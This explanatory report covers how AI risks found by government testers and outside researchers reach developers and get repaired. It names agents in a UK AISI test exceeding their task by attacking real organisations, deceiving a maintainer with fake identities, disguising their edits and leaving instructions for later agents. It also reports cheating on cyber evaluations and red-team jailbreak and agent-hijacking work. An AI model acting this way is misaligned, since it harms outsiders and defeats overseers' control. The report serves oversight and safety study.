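# How AI risks found by governments and outside researchers get back to developers, and who fixes them

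## The path from a discovered risk to a repair

A dangerous AI model usually stays dangerous until somebody changes it, and the people who discover the danger often can't change the model themselves. Government testing institutes, regulators, university researchers, customers and journalists all find faults in models that a company has trained. For a discovery to make a model safer, the company has to hear about it and repair the model, and then somebody has to check whether the repair works. This process, together with sharing the lesson with other companies, is a feedback loop.

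Governments have run such feedback loops in older industries for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how officials in other fields collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but did not). These reports let companies keep learning about a product after it goes on sale, and they narrow the gap between what an industry and its regulator know. The corresponding public bodies for AI models date from 2023 or later, and much of their work depends on developers' consent.

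The company that trains a model is its developer (EU law calls it the provider). An organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or work is a deployer. The division of labour between them became more complicated once models began to work as agents, which can browse, run code and submit forms by themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had got out of their test environments and broken into real organisations' systems, as Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

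### Seven steps

The path has seven steps: discovering the risk, notifying the developer, judging how severe the risk is, deciding who must act, making the repair, checking that repair, and sharing the lesson with other developers.

A government laboratory may find a risk before a model is released, a researcher may find one while experimenting on a public product, or a company may find one in its server logs after an AI agent has broken in. Automated monitoring misses many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs of a problem are also often split among the developer, its cloud provider and the firms that build on the model, so none of them sees the whole. Near misses are the easiest to overlook because there is no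 victim to complain, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them.

The developer then has to learn of the finding. A government tester may hand over a report under an agreement, or a regulator may write a letter. Independent researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw and then publish after an agreed time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, advises developers to open a channel for reports from affected third parties. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Reporting fails when the finder has nobody to write to, or when the report reaches someone with no authority to act on it. Reports can also come late. Hoefer (2026),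 in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes when an incident happens from when someone detects it and when someone reports it. A legal deadline that runs from detection does not shorten the wait before detection.

Next comes severity. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. In practice developers have no common scale for ranking incidents. The American agencies ask each developer to set its own criteria and scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. What the law offers instead is categories. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act involves:

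- death or serious harm to health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

US state laws on the most capable models use a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". Severity judgments fail when the finder and the developer use different scales, so that one treats a problem as routine when the other considers it an emergency.

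Someone must then decide who has to act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Google had trained the model, the laboratory was responsible for the test, and the three companies owned the systems that were breached. Each of them could have repaired something. This step fails when every party can plausibly say that another should act.

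A repair is a change that makes the harm less likely to recur. Switching an agent off is only containment, because it ends the harm but leaves the cause in place. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't specify whether that is the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Repairs fail when they block the example that the finder reported but not similar ones. The risk is greatest with jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, because an attacker can reword the prompt.

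A remedy check is a test, by someone other than the developer, of whether the repair worked. The check fails when nobody does it, or when the developer chooses the tester and decides how much the tester may see. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. This is also the step that policy discussions most easily overlook. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries' incident systems on six criteria, none of which is whether anyone tested the repair. The criteria include an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses and published records of how officials handled specific incidents.

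The last step is sharing the lesson with other developers, which fails when the finding stays within one company or between a company and its tester. Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. Public databases are of limited help. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the AI Incident Database, which its founders modelled on aviation's accident records. Aviation's records come from long investigations by specialists, whereas the AI database relies mostly on press reports,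 which seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake.

### Where a repair can be made

There are seven places where somebody can change something after a discovery, and different people control them.

| Place | What a repair there might be | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Further training, so that the model refuses a class of requests or keeps to its task | The developer |
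| Its safeguards | A new classifier (a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones) | Usually the developer |
| The product around it | Removing a feature, or limiting who may use it | Whoever runs the product, often the developer |
| The test environment | Cutting off internet access, or using machines that serve for one test only | The developer or an outside laboratory |
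| Internal procedures | Rules on who watches a test, who may restart it and whom to notify | The developer's management |
| The deployer's settings | Fewer permissions for an agent, or human approval before it acts | The deployer |
| Third parties' systems | Patching the flaw that the agent used | The systems' owners |

The top two rows overlap because safeguards, in the broad sense, cover anything a developer adds to prevent harmful use or behaviour, including refusal training. They differ in practice because a developer can put a new classifier in front of a model faster than it can retrain the model, but the model still has the dangerous ability. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy without the classifier.

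The right place for a repair depends on what went wrong. After a jailbreak, the natural repair is to the safeguards, since a person set out to defeat them. The American agencies separately define a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. Much of their advice on preventing control incidents is about the test environment. They advise developers to give agents only the access a task requires, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

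Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they warn in the guidance against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading companies do depend almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read.

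Where a repair is made also determines who can check it. Anyone with an account can retype a jailbreak and see whether it still works. But an outsider needs the company's permission or legal authority to check whether it has changed its test environment or its rules for restarting an agent.

### Systemic risk in two EU laws

The EU places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". The EU AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Recital 110,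 an explanatory passage of the Act, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. According to the recital, the risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and varies with its autonomy and access to tools, so connecting a model to new tools can make it riskier without any retraining.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses the same phrase for risks from very large platforms and search engines. The risks it covers are the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and to people's well-being. None of these depends on how capable an AI model is. A company that trains a model and also runs a large platform can have duties under both laws.

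### The bodies involved

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's model-testing body, and it works with developers by agreement.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; by October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
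- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, with legal powers to investigate, and under Recital 163 of the AI Act a scientific panel can send it alerts that trigger an investigation.
- State agencies in the US receive the reports that state laws require; in California this is the Office of Emergency Services.
- Consumer regulators oversee products whether or not AI is in them, as the US road safety agency NHTSA does with its portal for reporting vehicle defects.
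- Outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research are private organisations that test models and help investigate incidents, usually with the developer's cooperation.

Critics quoted by Johnson think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small groups of this last kind, and ask why the companies do not hire established cybersecurity firms.

### What makes a developer act

Some repairs follow from voluntary agreements. According to Fischer and Presta, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Such agreements can give testers access that no law would give them, but developers can decline to sign or later withdraw.

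A duty to report compels a developer to tell an authority what happened, but it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problem. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape, so the duties come mainly from the states and the EU. Recital 115 of the AI Act goes a little further than notice of a serious incident, calling for relevant information about it and "possible corrective measures". In its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond. The Forum represents companies that would be subject to such mandates, but the warning is sound, because an authority can receive a perfect report and lack the staff or power to act on it.

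An order to correct gives officials the missing power to require a repair. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legally mandated regime that would both track and counter national security threats from AI systems already in use. It groups the development of the most advanced AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. Ordering a correction is as difficult technically as it is legally, because officials need to know which change to demand and at which of the seven places. Without that knowledge, they may order a whole product off the market.

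Publicity and lawsuits work without any AI law, though unevenly. Of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database after its editors began recording responses, only 5.8% had a public response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues also found that having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with better accountability; many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The sample is skewed towards incidents the press covers, and a company may repair something without announcing it, so the figure is a better measure of acknowledgement than of repair. Lawsuits also give companies that fear them a reason to write less down, because a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew of it would, as Hoefer observes, help a plaintiff as much as it would help other developers.

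### Six questions for each case

The nine cases differ in country, technology and law. Six questions make them comparable:

1. Who found the problem?
2. How did the developer learn of it?
3. What did a law, an order or an agreement require the developer to do?
4. What changed, and in which of the seven places?
5. Who checked the change? A developer's own test does not count as a remedy check.
6. Which other developers learned of the problem, and in enough detail to look for it in their own models?

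## British and American government testers working with OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model browses websites and acts on them for its user. CAISI had received early access, which helped its staff learn how the system worked. Under a voluntary agreement, they then red-teamed the released product, attacking it with OpenAI's consent to find its weaknesses. CAISI had already spent more than a year measuring what OpenAI's models could do in fields such as hacking and biology, but the partnership had not tested an agent's security before.

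The testers found two previously unknown software flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. By OpenAI's account, CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, though CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that view to OpenAI's engineers. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while it works. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Someone who knew only conventional software security might have accepted the initial assessment and never reported the flaws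 as serious.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. ChatGPT Agent was already public, so its users had been exposed for some time before CAISI found the problem. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix. CAISI later made this kind of check on the new safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Repeated rounds of testing

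UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and had retesting built into it. From May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, the British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack it again.

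OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports this way. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in how the company enforced its usage policies or to further training of its classifiers. One group of flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone could easily have missed these flaws, but UK AISI also tested the complete product as users would encounter it. OpenAI kept a set of the universal jailbreaks that worked against its monitoring and used them to measure its improvements.

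OpenAI reports that UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger many warnings. OpenAI infers that it would probably catch and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. The tests did not show this directly because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

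Both institutes did similar work on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks. They tested several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched a weakness after the testers found that certain false statements in a prompt could get harmful content past the classifiers. Anthropic went further after they found a universal jailbreak that disguised a whole harmful exchange, restructuring its safeguards to address the underlying type of attack. Such a redesign would be much harder for a developer that received only one working prompt from a stranger, with no explanation of why it worked.

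Anthropic had not fixed everything by the time it published. The government testers had recently built a system that refines attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using the universal jailbreak that system produced to improve its defences.

UK AISI has continued to find ways past safeguards. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In a June exchange that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. So the safeguards became harder to break during the 2025 rounds but could still be broken. Automation also makes it harder to compare the effort required over time, because computing power now replaces some of the work experts did by hand.

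### Why the repairs came quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers access that ordinary attackers don't have. Both companies provided prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in use, and versions of the models with protections removed. A tester can use these to develop an attack against an undefended model, then restore the defences in stages to see which one fails. OpenAI also let UK AISI read the chain of thought of its monitoring models, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it reaches a verdict. This helped the testers see why a monitor had missed something.

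Anthropic gave the testers its classifiers' scores as the tests ran, so they could see whether a small change brought an attack closer to success. A refusal alone would have shown only that the attempt failed. The company also shared the vulnerabilities it already knew about and its detailed rules on what the classifiers should block, which helped the testers focus their search.

Repairs went faster because the testers dealt directly with engineers. OpenAI's technical teams met UK AISI about once a week and used the results of each round of testing to prepare special configurations for the next. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. The people who had broken a safeguard could therefore explain the failure directly to the people able to change it.

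OpenAI and Anthropic could also act quickly because nearly all the changes were to safeguards and products they controlled, and they didn't need anyone else's cooperation. None of the published repairs required either company to withdraw a model or give up a profitable feature. It is hard to know whether they would have acted as fast if a finding had required that.

### What the arrangement lacks

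The institutes had no right to any of this access. By the end of 2025, UK AISI's relationships with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere were part of memoranda of understanding with the British government, and it had a research partnership with Google DeepMind, according to its review of the year. In 2024 a Commons committee found that UK AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at an international summit in November 2023. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

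Neither company describes a duty to repair what the testers find. OpenAI says it assessed more than a dozen reports and gives examples of what it changed, but it does not say whether every report led to a repair. Readers can't tell whether any weaknesses remained or how serious they were.

The public record comes almost entirely from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published in September 2025, is a brief notice that refers readers to the two companies' posts for details. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, and the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had discussed disclosure in a publication earlier that month. But the companies also left out most dates, severity ratings and test results. Other developers could usefully learn which broad types of attack had worked, but they would have to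 rediscover the details before they could test their own models for the same faults.

### An incident in UK AISI's own tests

In July 2026, UK AISI had a problem of its own to fix. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, its staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

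On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff discovered that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, published the following week.

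The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. UK AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

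The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close and that alert people, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

These figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosted the project, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise.

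The test's design was part of the cause. UK AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it concedes that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by the intended route. The institute also had not told the agents what they must not do online, which is one of the five possible factors that the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises from the institute's technical report.

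But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still acted against outsiders, which suggests that the models' training was also part of the problem.

Earlier findings had given some warning. In April, UK AISI had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and the agent had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. On 21 July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Seven months earlier, a British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, had said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The test design was reasonable at that time but had become unsafe by the summer.

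### Who changed what

UK AISI took responsibility for the test environment. It said it would set finer controls on which parts of the internet its cyber ranges could reach, and would require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It promised real-time monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and checks that each task was solvable by the intended route. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

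CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that, in response, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for working with outside testers, focusing on higher-risk evaluations. It would also assess testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI had a second reason for the review, because on 29 July a private testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly left OpenAI's models with internet access and they had broken into a real website. Irregular told OpenAI that it had since added safeguards to its test environment.

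In its first statement, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely and promised an investigation, but announced no specific change. It later published some changes to its alignment and security work, which it presented as a response to three other incidents. In those incidents, which Anthropic had reported on 30 July, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

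The division of work between tester and developer had been unclear. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side expected tests with internet access to run differently. OpenAI and Irregular are now preparing a white paper on containing models during tests, which could help other labs avoid the same confusion.

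To check the remedy, UK AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope. UK AISI has also tested whether newer models behave the same way, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.) Better test environments can contain this behaviour, but a model released after the incident still had the tendency.

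UK AISI disclosed its incident voluntarily, which is how most such information has emerged. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

### The Commons committee and the government

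In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. UK AISI and senior officials appeared last.

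The committee published its findings on 18 November. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises UK AISI's work and credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible, but identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Three of them correspond closely to the weaknesses of the voluntary channel:

- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
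- Developers have no general duty to report incidents.
- Nobody has adequate power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. The 2025 collaborations provide little evidence about such disputes, because in every published example the company accepted the finding and worked on it. The committee proposes several measures to close the gaps, including targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It recognises that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

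Ministers have so far responded mainly in public statements. In September, before the report appeared, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how the companies manage risks. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He welcomed the principles as similar to his committee's, but asked whether the companies would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from conversations with the companies, some of which were worried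 themselves.

Burnham wants to pursue these principles through an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Until then, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government's cyber security bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, but it is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers.

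On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent testing before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, as Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. The government can also point to results, since a minister had told the House of Lords in January that collaboration with companies had improved the security of AI models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

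Losing access is a serious concern because UK AISI's best work in 2025 depended on unreleased prototypes and help from the companies' engineers, and a law can compel a company to hand over a model more easily than it can compel that help. But the argument also depends on developers being willing to withhold their products from Britain rather than submit to a test. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. A duty to report incidents would be a smaller step than compulsory testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic already face reporting duties in the EU and some American states.

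## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on passing sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to order the company to deny foreign nationals access to the model. Anthropic then switched it off for everyone. The US government had no law written for halting a model, and the British government has no legal power to halt one.

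### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using its strongest models in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Without the safeguards, Fable 5's users would have had access to the same abilities.

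The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had already attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

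That source spoke to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which has the most detailed account of the next two days. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is unclear whether Amazon had told Anthropic before calling the officials. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

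An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic did not comply.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for all users. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

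On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That sequence makes sense if the worry is who holds a technology, but it is an odd way to deal with a flaw in Fable's safeguards.

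### What the letter left out

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items at unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence.

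The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic found no specific details of the security concern in the letter, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The letter was therefore nearly useless as a defect report. The engineers had to work from a copy of a report that Anthropic believed, but did not know, was the reason for the order. A year earlier, by contrast, CAISI had reported a working attack on ChatGPT Agent directly to OpenAI.

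Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked about the same gaps in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their twelve questions included what technical evaluations he had relied on, who had done them, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to remedy the problem before the order, what criteria the department would use to lift it, and who would decide.

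### The new classifier

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It made its repair in the safeguards and described no change to the underlying model.

Fable's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Harmful and harmless requests in this field look similar because defenders and attackers search for flaws in much the same way. Anthropic had therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for earlier models. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique, which involved routine defensive work, got Fable to answer only requests within this margin, not the dangerous ones.

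Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report. By Anthropic's measurement, the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Users see a notice when Fable blocks a request, and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

The figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in a hundred gets through and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic has other defences against repeated attempts, including monitoring for patterns of misuse, and it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variations.

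Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users complained that the model had become more restricted on coding tasks. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the fix made the model worse for programmers and hardly any safer.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, so the fix was checked by someone other than the developer. According to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much the new safeguards improved on the old ones. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order and needed grounds for lifting it.

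A later outside test fits the favourable verdict. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Less than $300 was enough to break Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, neither of which the government had taken off the market.

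### How serious was the Amazon finding?

Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of those vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

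Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model what normal defenders would ask, and that it had done exactly what it was meant to do. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...". If she is right, there was no jailbreak. Anthropic did not go that far, because it accepted that the researchers had got round a safeguard.

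The finding looks a little worse under Anthropic's own rules than the company suggested. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should stop. The company classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, but writing exploits as high-risk, and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Fable had produced exploit code for Amazon's researchers. The code may have been easy to write, but a safeguard had failed to stop something Anthropic meant it to stop. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit.

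The government's official reasons are brief. In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. In the letter of 26 June, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that engagement with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. When he announced the end of the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not explain in any of these statements what the risk had been or how much the new classifier reduced it.

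Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, faced questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessments.

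Unnamed officials gave Axios fuller reasons. One said the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level should go through the administration first, so that national security agencies could harden their own systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

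These reasons partly answer Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The comparison covers what Amazon's researchers got from Fable, but officials also had to consider what somebody else might get with the same technique. A weak model can be expected to reproduce an easy demonstration, so a more useful test would be to try the technique on the difficult vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic said on the night of the order that the findings disclosed to it gave attackers nothing specific to Mythos, and it said the same after two weeks of joint review. That review had not happened by the Friday afternoon, so officials had good reason to ask for a short pause while somebody checked.

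The case for keeping the models offline for 18 days is much weaker. Kessler attributed the risk assessment to CAISI, but Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. They may have reached that view only after the order. If so, the department acted before it had the evidence.

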